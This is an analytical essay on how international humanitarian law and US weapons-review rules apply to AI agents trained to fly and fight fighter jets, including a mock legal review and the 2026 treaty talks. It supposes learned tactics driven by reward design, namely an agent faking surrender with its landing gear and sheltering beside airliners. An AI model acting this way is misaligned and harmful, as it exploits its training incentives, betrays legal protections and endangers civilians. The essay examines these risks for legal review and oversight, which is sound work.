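The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on states and people, who keep those duties even when an agent locks onto its own target. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), repeats that the obligations rest on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If a learned tactic leads to an unlawful attack, someone who built, approved or launched the agent may have to answer for it, depending largely on what that person could have expected.

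### The rules and whom they bind

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions with more than 170 parties. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty begins at the study stage. The article lets each state decide who does the review, what tests are needed and whether to publish the result.

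Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or method that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the Protocol requires. The article also sets out the rule of proportionality, which bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

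Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. A head-on pass lasts under two seconds, so nobody on the ground could call one off. Either the agent must detect such a problem, or people must choose the time, place and target so that it is unlikely to arise.

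These two articles are meant mainly to protect people on the ground. Under Article 49, they cover air combat that may affect civilians on land but otherwise leave the existing law of air warfare unchanged. Article 57 adds that forces at sea or in the air must take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors respect for the Geneva Conventions, described this in its 1987 commentary as slightly less demanding than a duty to take all feasible precautions.

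No treaty in force deals specifically with one aircraft fighting another. The closest equivalent is the HPCR Manual of 2009, in which experts convened by a Harvard research programme restated the existing law of air and missile warfare. It is not legally binding, but it is more specific about aircraft than the Protocol is.

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined it either. Customary law still binds these states. It consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, and it bans indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. The United States is also a party to the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid killing by treachery and killing an enemy who has surrendered.

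It is less clear whether customary law requires a legal review of new weapons. The HPCR Manual lists review as a duty of every state, but Natalia Jevglevskaja (2018), in *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law*, found too little evidence of state practice to support a customary duty. The United States reviews its weapons under its own directives, so for an American fighter the dispute matters mainly for what those reviews must cover.

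### The head-on attack under these rules

A head-on gun attack on an enemy fighter is lawful in itself, because the fighter is a military objective and the cannon is an ordinary weapon. Neither the Protocol nor the HPCR Manual sets a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum angle for a shot.

The law also lets commanders decide how much danger to accept for their own forces. An uncrewed jet that learned to ram enemy fighters would alarm its owners and be little different from a guided missile, but the ramming alone would not be unlawful.

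The legal concern is the risk to people on the ground. An F-16's cannon fires about 100 rounds a second, so an agent that fired throughout a 1.7-second pass would use about 170, a third of what the aircraft carries. Rounds that missed would fall to the ground, as would the target. Ignoring air resistance, an aircraft destroyed in level flight at 15,000 feet and 750 feet per second would take about 30 seconds to fall and land up to four miles ahead. The stray rounds and the wreckage travel in roughly the same direction after an attack from behind, but in opposite directions after a head-on attack, which puts people at risk on both sides of the point where the shot was fired.

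This makes no difference over open sea. Over a city, a commander would have to weigh the likely deaths against the advantage of destroying the fighter, which would be large if the fighter were about to bomb that city. The agent that beat Banger could not have made this judgement, because it received its altitude but no information about who lived below. People would have had to make the judgement for it by choosing where it was allowed to fight.

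### Learned tactics that would raise legal problems

Nobody has reported ACE's agents using the following hypothetical tactics, but each could arise in training if the simulator included the elements that tactic requires.

Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. Ordinary deception, such as decoys, false radio messages and feints, is lawful. An agent that spiralled down as if badly hit would probably also be within the law, because a damaged fighter is still a legitimate target until its crew surrenders.

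Suppose, however, that engineers train a league of agents to treat lowered landing gear as a surrender signal and hold fire when they see it. An agent could then lower its gear, approach without being shot at, turn, and fire first. If the reward counts only kills and losses, self-play will favour this trick, so the rule meant to protect surrendering opponents would have created an incentive to fake surrender.

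Article 37 refers to intent, and an agent has none in the legal sense. If nobody knew about the trick, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone had meant to betray the enemy's confidence. The case would be much easier if testers had seen the trick in simulation and a commander had sent the agent out anyway. The HPCR Manual has a simpler rule for a related case, which forbids aircraft from ever misusing distress codes, signals or frequencies. A reviewer can rule out many such tricks by checking the agent's list of controls. PHANG-MAN, for example, had no control for a radio or the landing gear, so it could not have learned a trick that used either, whatever training had rewarded.

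An agent might also attack people who are out of the fight. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as surrendering or incapacitated. Because of the words "should recognise", an air force can't escape the rule by giving its agent no means of noticing. But even people find surrender hard to recognise in the air. Under the HPCR Manual, crews who want to surrender should do everything feasible to make that clear, for example by radio on a distress frequency. According to a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet, pilots often pursue a disabled aircraft until it is destroyed, because they can neither verify its condition nor enforce a surrender.

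The rule on parachutes is clearer. Article 42 forbids attacking people as they parachute from an aircraft in distress, and requires giving them a chance to surrender if they land in enemy territory. It does not protect paratroopers. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said in 1987 that the United States supported the rule even though it rejected the Protocol. An agent could not have learned to follow this rule in the Trials, because aircraft there flew as well when nearly destroyed as when undamaged, and had no crew to bale out. An agent trained this way learns to treat an opponent as dangerous until it is destroyed, and never encounters a situation in which it should stop shooting sooner.

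A well-meant penalty could teach an agent to use an airliner as cover. Suppose that a kill scores 1 point, that either side loses 5 points for hitting an airliner, and that a shot taken near the airliner has a 20% chance of hitting it. The expected penalty for the shot is 0.2 × 5, or 1 point, so even a certain kill would bring no gain on average. The opponents learn not to fire near airliners, and the agent learns to stay beside one because it is safe there.

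The HPCR Manual requires particular care for airliners and presumes, in case of doubt, that they are not contributing to military action. Customary law bans the use of civilians as shields, as does Article 51, though under Article 49 that ban may not cover an airliner high above the sea. If one side did use an airliner as a shield, the other would still have to take precautions to protect the passengers. An engineer could remove the incentive by penalising the agent for approaching any civilian aircraft as well as for hitting one, but someone would first have to think of the tactic or find it in the replays.

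### What has to be foreseeable

The Protocol uses words such as "expected" and "anticipated" without defining them. A UN court set out a test for proportionality in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

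Under this test, ignorance helps a commander only if it was reasonable. If an agent had hidden behind an airliner in 3 of 1,000 simulated fights, a commander could not safely claim surprise by not having read the test report. That claim would be much stronger if the tactic had never appeared in testing and nothing in the reward had suggested it.

Legal reviews use a slightly different standard. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, a reviewer considers the weapon's normal use as anticipated at the time, and need not foresee every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. This distinction fits learned tactics badly, because letting an agent do what it learned in training isn't misuse. A tactic that appears in nearly every fight, as Falco's opening did, is surely part of normal use even if its developers never asked for it. A tactic that appears in one fight in 10,000 is harder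 to classify, and no treaty sets a rate below which a reviewer may ignore it.

The ICRC argues that a commander who can't anticipate what a weapon will strike can't meet the duties in Articles 51 and 57 to verify the target, weigh the harm and limit the effects. In 2021 it therefore recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General called for a ban on those whose effects "cannot be predicted", according to Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023). The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on use where the effects can't be anticipated and limited. It also supports a separate requirement that a system's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

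Falco's head-on attack would be allowed under the proposed ban in most settings, because its effect, damage to one enemy fighter, was easy to anticipate. The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these are much less likely to turn out to be protected than a bus that carried soldiers an hour ago. An enemy fighter is clearly such a target.

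The explainability requirement is harder to meet. Heron could explain in general why its agent attacked from the front, at least in hindsight, but not why the agent turned left at a particular moment. If states required explanations of individual manoeuvres, probably no agent that flies by a deep neural network could meet the requirement.

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability (what a system will do) from understandability (why it does it). It divides predictability into technical and operational kinds. A system is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions, which also depends on the surroundings and the enemy.

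By these definitions, Falco's type of attack was predictable by the time it met Banger, but its individual turns were not, and its policy was hard to understand at any level of detail. A system can also be understandable but unpredictable. An engineer can read every line of a hand-written program and still fail to predict how a long fight between two copies of it will end. Michel's distinction is useful because requiring a system to be predictable doesn't make it understandable, or vice versa. A commander deciding whether to launch mostly needs predictability, while an investigator deciding whether a bad attack will happen again also needs to understand the system.

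The opposing view is that the law requires people to foresee effects but not manoeuvres. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that autonomy alone does not make a weapon indiscriminate. Governments have made related arguments. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the United States pointed out that humanitarian law doesn't itself require human control. The United Kingdom accepted this but replied that people must be able to make informed judgements about using such weapons and control their effects.

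This view is closer to the wording of the treaties. Articles 51 and 57 refer to effects, losses and damage, and commanders have never had to predict a human pilot's next turn. It also gives the most natural answer for the head-on attack, which is that the commander needs to know that the agent will shoot at this enemy fighter, in this area, with this gun, but can leave the angle to the agent.

But manoeuvres can change the effects. A 300-second fight at 750 feet per second could move more than 40 miles in a straight line, from the sea to the suburbs of a city. A geofence would prevent that without anyone having to predict the manoeuvres, but it would not stop an agent from sheltering beside airliners, where the manoeuvre itself endangers civilians. The effects view is therefore right about most of what an agent does in a dogfight, provided someone has checked for the few types of tactic that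 change who may be hurt.

### Is a learned tactic a new method of warfare?

Article 36 covers methods as well as weapons. If a learned tactic counts as a new method, a state may have to review it even though it has already reviewed the aircraft, the gun and the software.

Several authorities define "method" broadly enough to include tactics. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews includes the way a weapon will be used under military doctrine and tactics, because a weapon may be lawful when used one way and unlawful when used another. The commentary to the HPCR Manual counts specific tactics, such as high-altitude bombing, as methods. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a similar restatement for cyber operations, edited by Schmitt, defines methods as the tactics, techniques and procedures used to conduct hostilities. An agent's habit of opening every fight with a frontal gun attack is a tactic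 in all of these senses.

One argument against requiring review of such tactics is that Article 36 covers methods a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts, and it is hard to see how a state could adopt a method it doesn't know about. The Tallinn Manual also supports a narrower duty for states outside the Protocol. Under its rules, all states must ensure that their means of cyber warfare are lawful, but only the Protocol's parties must review new methods. A practical objection is that each retrained policy might contain dozens of recurring behaviours that someone could call tactics, and a review of every one would never finish.

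The argument from adoption is much weaker once testers have seen the tactic. A state that keeps an agent because it wins with frontal attacks has adopted frontal attacks, even if no person designed them. But the method isn't new. German fighter pilots attacked American bombers head-on from late 1942, and they didn't need a legal review to establish that this was lawful. The agent's aim was unusually steady, but greater accuracy rarely makes a lawful tactic unlawful.

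The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 proposes a fresh review when a change significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or the system's anticipated effects. This is a more workable trigger than novelty. Retraining that taught an agent to attack head-on instead of chasing might not meet the threshold, since the agent would still shoot at the same aircraft with the same gun. Retraining that taught it to shelter beside airliners clearly would. However, engineers have to notice the habit before they can refer it to a lawyer.

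### The treaty talks of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The convention's expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement.

The draft text's treatment of predictability changed several times. The December 2025 version would prohibit the use of LAWS if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A few weeks later, participants complained that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The July 2026 version, which the ICRC endorsed, restored these words and included explainability. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed legal terms,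 and he kept the paragraph but added clarifications, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, which Austria and Brazil regretted.

The December draft's definition covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. On the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. He also distinguished between a category of targets, from which the system chooses, and a specific group that the people responsible have chosen, such as a particular formation. A dogfighting agent told to attack any enemy fighter it finds would fall within the definition, but one that could only fight a formation chosen by an officer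 seems to fall outside it, however inventive its manoeuvres.

Under the December draft, states should also ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during use. A frozen policy like Falco's would satisfy this. It can still produce a manoeuvre that nobody has seen, but that doesn't change the mission's targets, area or duration. Türkiye recorded a similar understanding of the corresponding paragraph in the September text. In its view, the paragraph did not preclude autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorised. As a state outside the Protocol, it added that it would conduct legal reviews only according to its own obligations.

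The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. According to the chair's summary the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The requirement concerns effects and does not mention individual manoeuvres. The text is not binding. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying that states had substantially diluted the text in the last hours, and reports that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement.

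Before the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, including 66 parties to the Convention. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

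The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. According to Digi24's *ONU a convenit să elaboreze reguli pentru armele autonome letale*, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiation", and the final text uses "elaboration" instead. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

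Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The Convention works by consensus, so one state's objection would be enough to keep a ban on unpredictable weapons out of the new instrument.

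## Reviewing a trained combat agent step by step

Until states agree on common rules, each reviews its weapons by its own procedure. Two public American texts would apply to an armed dogfighting agent. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs how the Pentagon tests and approves autonomous weapons. The US Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018) is the instruction its lawyers follow when reviewing a weapon. Neither mentions machine learning by name, so a reviewer must work out how rules about modified weapons and changed algorithms apply when engineers retrain a policy.

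The directive may soon change. The 2023 version was the first major update since 2012 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. The Air Force's instruction also still appears to be in force.

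Outsiders can't look up how a review of this kind has gone. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been through the senior review set out in the 2012 directive. When asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through it, a defence official would not comment on individual systems (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

### What the reviewer reviews

In a weapons review, lawyers normally examine the weapon and leave pilots' habits to instructors and commanders. A learned agent's habits are part of the equipment, and a commander can't brief it to fight differently.

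An agent that flies a fighter probably needs a legal review under the Air Force's instruction, even though the instruction's definition of a weapon excludes launch platforms, including aircraft, and could be read narrowly to cover only the fighter's gun. The instruction also covers weapon systems, which include the means of delivery, and it requires a review of any use that earlier reviews did not reasonably contemplate. Having a neural network aim the gun is surely such a use. The Pentagon's directive separately requires a legal review whenever a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.

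The reviewer should therefore treat the whole combination as one item and record each part of it.

| Part | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The exact file of weights (the numbers that training tuned) | It determines how the agent responds |
| Training | Reward code, opponents and simulator version | They show which tactics training encouraged |
| Monitor | Its limits, its backup manoeuvre and who can switch it off | The same policy may fight differently without it |
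| Sensors | What the agent learns about targets and civilians | It can't avoid what it can't detect |
| Aircraft | The controls the agent has and the type of processor | Missing controls rule out some tricks, and rounding can change a fight |
| Gun | What decides when to fire, and for how long | Stray rounds can hit people on the ground |

The reward is the best clue to tactics that no test has yet brought out, so it would be a mistake for a programme office to leave it out, even though it isn't on board when the aircraft flies. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect in September 2026 already requires developers who use AI to write or test code to record the models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers AI that helps write software, not policies that fly aircraft, but a similar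 record would work for combat agents.

### Why the weights have to stay frozen

A review applies to a particular policy. The rules of the Trials kept Falco's policy fixed throughout its match with Banger. If an agent kept learning in combat, its policy after the first fight would no longer be the one the lawyers had reviewed.

ACE's engineers, by contrast, changed their agents almost daily. This was reasonable for an experiment, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests and experiments. But a lawyer who received the whole flight record at the end would have had to work out which flights used the version under review.

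Engineers can check that a file hasn't changed by computing a short code, called a hash, from all the numbers in it. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. A lawyer with no knowledge of machine learning can compare the hash in the test report with the hash of the file on the aircraft.

Matching hashes prove that the policy is unchanged, but not that it will behave the same way. PHANG-MAN's policy won some fights on one type of graphics processor that it lost on another. A frozen policy can also act in ways not seen before when an enemy tries something new.

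### One review before training and one after

Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A preliminary legal review must come before the first approval, and a full legal review before the second.

These are useful moments to review a learned agent. Before formal development, the final policy probably doesn't exist, so the lawyer can study only the reward, the simulator and the test plans. By the time of the review before fielding, testers may already have flown the policy thousands of times.

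The early review can prevent mistakes that a later one could not detect. If the simulator contains only two opposing aircraft, as in the Trials, running more fights will not show what the agent does near an airliner. The lawyer can ask the engineers to add civilian traffic, crews who bale out and aircraft that try to surrender. Adding these is much easier before training than after it. If they first appear in the final tests, the agent will not have trained with them and may behave almost randomly.

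### Fixing the conditions of use

A request for Air Force review must describe the weapon, how it is guided, its intended use (including the types of target), and the effects its developers reasonably anticipate. The developers must also supply the tests and computer models on which they based that forecast.

The most important condition is who chooses the target. The directive makes much the same distinction as the chair of the treaty talks. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects its individual targets or a specific group of them. An agent that chooses which enemy fighters to attack normally needs the senior approvals, but one with the same weights doesn't if it can fight only a formation that an operator has selected. Both agents could attack head-on, and both need a legal review.

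The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed or uncrewed vehicles. An air force might claim this exemption for an uncrewed jet that only fights off attackers. But the exemption covers materiel targets, and it is doubtful whether a fighter with a pilot in it is only materiel. The operator must also be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A head-on pass is too short for that, though a distant operator could call the jet off before the pass began.

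The weapon must also finish each engagement within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. A clock and a geofence can enforce these limits, but in a dogfight an aircraft that turns for home may give its opponent an easy shot from behind. The reviewer should check how the agent breaks off and how often it survives. If it seldom survives, commanders will be tempted to set the limits too wide.

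### What the tests have to show

The directive requires realistic testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. The directive doesn't quantify "sufficient confidence", but it makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

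Testing an agent only against the opponents it trained with does not meet this standard, because those opponents have stopped adapting. An exploiter, trained solely to beat the agent, comes much closer to what the directive describes. Test pilots who have studied the agent's replays could also try to beat it.

The testers mainly have to look for what the directive calls an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes unacceptable harm to civilians. Falco's attack would not count, even if it surprised people, as long as it hit only the intended enemy, but an ordinary attack from behind on the wrong aircraft would.

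The directive requires engineers who change a system after initial operational testing to look for new "operating states", which it defines as variables that reflect the system's status. This requirement suits older software better than neural networks. In a conventional autopilot, the states might be "climbing", "cruising" and "landing". A retrained neural network may keep the same modes but fight quite differently within one of them, and a tester who checked only for new modes would report no change. It would be better to list the tactics in replays from before and after retraining and compare how often each appears.

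### How a tactic can escape review

The Air Force's instruction requires every review to consider whether any specific rule of law prohibits or restricts the weapon. If no rule prohibits it, the reviewer considers whether the weapon is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering and whether its user can direct it at a specific military objective. An agent with an ordinary cannon and a reliable way to identify enemy fighters would probably pass, whatever angle it shot from.

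Reviewers don't have to address legal problems with how a unit will use the weapon, though they may note any that could affect a decision to invest. The unit has to deal with such problems when it plans an attack. This division works for a gun with a human pilot, who can choose not to fire towards a town. A commander who launches a trained agent chooses the place, the time and perhaps the target, but training has already settled much of how the agent will fight. If the lawyer leaves the agent's tactics to the commander, and the commander treats them as part of a weapon that lawyers have approved, nobody reviews them.

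The directive is broader, requiring legal reviews of autonomous weapons to address consistency with all applicable law, in particular the law of war. A reviewer could reasonably take this to include any tactic the commander can't change.

The United Kingdom and Australia are parties to Additional Protocol I, so they must review new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. If retraining gave an agent a new way of fighting, their lawyers would have to consider whether this was a new method of warfare, even if no part of the aircraft had changed. The US Air Force's instruction covers weapons and cyber capabilities but not methods, so an American lawyer would have to treat the same tactic as a modification or an unforeseen use. States need not publish their reviews, so it is hard to know how much this difference matters in practice.

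### A mock review of an agent that attacks head-on

The following case and its numbers are invented. An air force wants to field an uncrewed jet with a 20-millimetre cannon and 500 rounds. The agent, a frozen policy, flies the jet and fires the gun. A commander draws an area on a map, and the agent attacks any aircraft there that the jet's sensors identify as an enemy fighter. The jet is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive. In 8,200 of 10,000 simulated fights, the agent opened with a head-on attack.

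The reviewer asks for the reward code, the list of training opponents, the catalogue of tactics and a random sample of replays. She also asks for every replay in which a civilian aircraft came within ten miles. In six of these, the agent stayed close to an airliner while the opponent held fire.

An airliner came within ten miles in 200 of the 10,000 fights, and the agent sheltered beside it in 6 of them, or 3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The programme office calls the overall rate of 0.06% negligible, but that rate depends on how often airliners are nearby. The tactic would never arise over open sea with no civilian traffic, but it might arise every few dozen fights near a busy air route.

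The reviewer then puts questions to the engineers.

| Question | Invented answer | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent itself decide when to fire? | Yes, since a later round of training | Sets aside all fights flown before that round |
| Who were the test opponents? | The training league and one exploiter | Asks a separate team to train another exploiter |
| Was the monitor on? | In all 10,000 fights | Asks for 1,000 more with it off |
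| What if the sensors lose the target's identity during a pass? | The agent may fire for another half-second, or about 50 rounds | Rules out use near friendly or civilian aircraft |
| Can it mistake a parachutist for a target? | No, it ignores anything slower than 150 miles per hour | Asks for a test with crews who bale out |

Falco never had to learn when to shoot, so the first answer would apply to any armed successor. An agent that had to decide when to fire would need new training, and its developers could not rely on Falco's record in the Trials.

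The reviewer finds the head-on attack lawful and doesn't require a 500-foot minimum distance, since the jet has no crew. But if the monitor enforces that distance in practice flights and commanders intend to lift the limit in war, she needs evidence of how the agent fights without it.

Until the engineers remove the sheltering tactic, the agent may fight only over the sea, in areas that a commander has checked for civilian ships and aircraft, and must withdraw if any enter. The engineers propose retraining it with a penalty for approaching airliners. If the retrained agent then flew 200 fights near airliners without sheltering, its true rate of sheltering could still be as high as 1.5%, by the zero-failure calculation used for ACE's flights. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 fights without sheltering, each with an airliner present.

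She also has to decide how far from land the agent must stay. Wreckage from 15,000 feet can land about four miles ahead. If the gun's engineers estimate that stray rounds travel at most five miles, a geofence five miles offshore with a ceiling of 15,000 feet would keep both wreckage and rounds off the coast. Without a geofence, the fight could drift more than 40 miles in 300 seconds, so the agent would have to start at least 45 miles out. Her approval therefore applies only while the monitor that enforces the geofence is switched on and working.

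A reviewer who followed only the Air Force's instruction could have left out all of these restrictions on the grounds that they concern how the agent is used. The commander would then have had to work them out, probably without the replays.

### Which retraining reopens the review

The Air Force's instruction gives no sensible result for retraining an agent, whether or not retraining counts as modifying a weapon. Read literally, it requires a new review for any modification of a weapon, however small. It exempts minor modifications only for cyber capabilities, which are tools for attacking an enemy's networks and information, and an agent that flies a fighter is not one. But if the agent counts as part of the aircraft and the aircraft is not a weapon, retraining would need no review at all.

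The cyber exemption has a problem as a model for learned agents, because it covers changes that "do not change the intended effects" of the tool. Retraining could teach an agent to hide behind airliners without changing its intended effects, so a similar exemption would cover that retraining.

Under the directive's better test, a modified weapon needs new senior approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside what officials approved. The directive doesn't specify whether new weights in an unchanged network count as a changed algorithm. They should, since the weights determine nearly everything the agent does. The need for new approvals also depends on the wording of the first approval. Any retraining may require them if officials approved one file, but most retraining won't if they approved any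 policy that comes from a stated training process and passes stated tests.

A change is material if it could affect who or what gets hurt. The reviewer might set these triggers for the agent in the mock review.

| Change | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new type of processor | No, if repeat tests show the same tactics | Single fights may end differently, but the risk to civilians is the same |
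| More training with the same reward | Only if a tactic that affects civilians or surrender appears or becomes more common | The reward alone doesn't determine the tactics |
| A higher penalty for losing its own aircraft | Probably not | Head-on attacks may become rare, but the targets and the gun stay the same |
| A lower penalty for approaching airliners | Yes | One altered number could bring the sheltering tactic back |
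| A rule to hold fire at a surrender signal | Yes | Agents may learn to fake the signal |
| Use over a city, with no change to the software | Yes | Wreckage and stray rounds could kill people below |

A reviewer can't use statistics alone to judge whether a change in tactics is material. Suppose a retrained version opens head-on in 78% of 10,000 fights instead of 82%. Chance almost certainly can't explain the difference, but the difference has no legal importance. Now suppose the new version feigns surrender in three of its 10,000 fights, and the old version in none of its 10,000. If both versions feigned surrender at the same low rate, all three cases would fall in the new version's fights one time in eight. The count is therefore weak evidence that retraining caused the tactic, but the lawyer should still watch all three replays.

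Enemy tactics can also change while the agent stays the same. The directive requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor the conditions the weapon operates in, and to retest it when changes in those conditions make this necessary. If an enemy learns to lure the agent towards a town before turning to fight, the old tests no longer support the approval, even though the agent's hash still matches.

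### Do reviewers have the expertise and the data?

Lawyers who review weapons already rely on other people's knowledge of ballistics and explosives. They could do the same for neural networks, which critics can fairly say lawyers aren't equipped to judge. The directive also sets up a working group from the Pentagon's legal, research, AI and testing offices to support the senior officials.

Without understanding the network, a lawyer can check whether the simulator included civilians, whether the people who tested the agent were independent of those who built it, and whether somebody has explained each odd fight. She has to rely on engineers to judge whether the simulated radar loses targets as often as a real one does, whether the exploiter had enough training to find a weakness, and whether two different tactics have been catalogued as one. She can ask them to put their judgement in writing,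 with reasons, and ask a second team whether it agrees.

The reviewer also needs the data, but a supplier may regard its reward code and training opponents as trade secrets. An air force that wants to review such an agent properly has to write access to them into the contract before it buys.

All this depends on having enough independent testers. Under the directive, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for major programmes, judges whether the weapons have met the standards, and directs further testing after changes. In May 2025, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its former size. The smaller office can still set standards, but it has fewer people to investigate odd replays. A Senate bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous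 systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The organisation that wanted to use an agent might then also test it.

The objection is therefore strong when a lawyer works alone from the developer's summary, but much weaker when independent testers have the agent, the simulator and enough time.

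### Can review keep up with retraining?

Engineers can retrain an agent overnight. Before a weapon is fielded, the directive requires tests to show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Requiring a new legal review for every correction could delay the removal of a dangerous tactic.

Much of the evidence is quick to produce, however. Thirty thousand simulated fights of one minute each come to 500 hours of flying. A hundred computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would finish them in half an hour. Software could then compare the new version's tactics with the old one's and send the lawyer only the differences that meet a trigger. Engineers can't speed up flight tests in the same way, so they would have to show that the simulator still matched the aircraft.

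The Pentagon has already tried to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered that their legal reviews take no more than 10 days once the reviewer has the necessary information, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. The services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Both rules could work for learned agents, but somebody would have to define a material change. The 10-day limit also wouldn't cover the time spent gathering information, which for a learned agent may well take longer than the legal analysis.

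The comparison software reports only the kinds of difference that engineers have set it to detect, and those engineers may be under pressure to deliver the next version. A lawyer could guard against both problems by watching a random sample of fights from every version, including those with no reported differences.

Pressure for speed is likely to grow. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to say that the pace of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The directive already lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need, but not the separate duty to carry out a legal review. The Air Force's instruction allows a late review in rare cases, but lawyers must finish it before anyone uses the weapon in a military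 operation.

An enemy who has found a trick that beats the agent won't wait for lawyers to review a new version. A commander may then have to choose between a reviewed version with a known weakness and a new version that has barely flown, or could use crewed fighters until the review is finished. If the new version passes its review but misbehaves in combat, going back to the old one should be as quick as swapping agents was on the X-62A.
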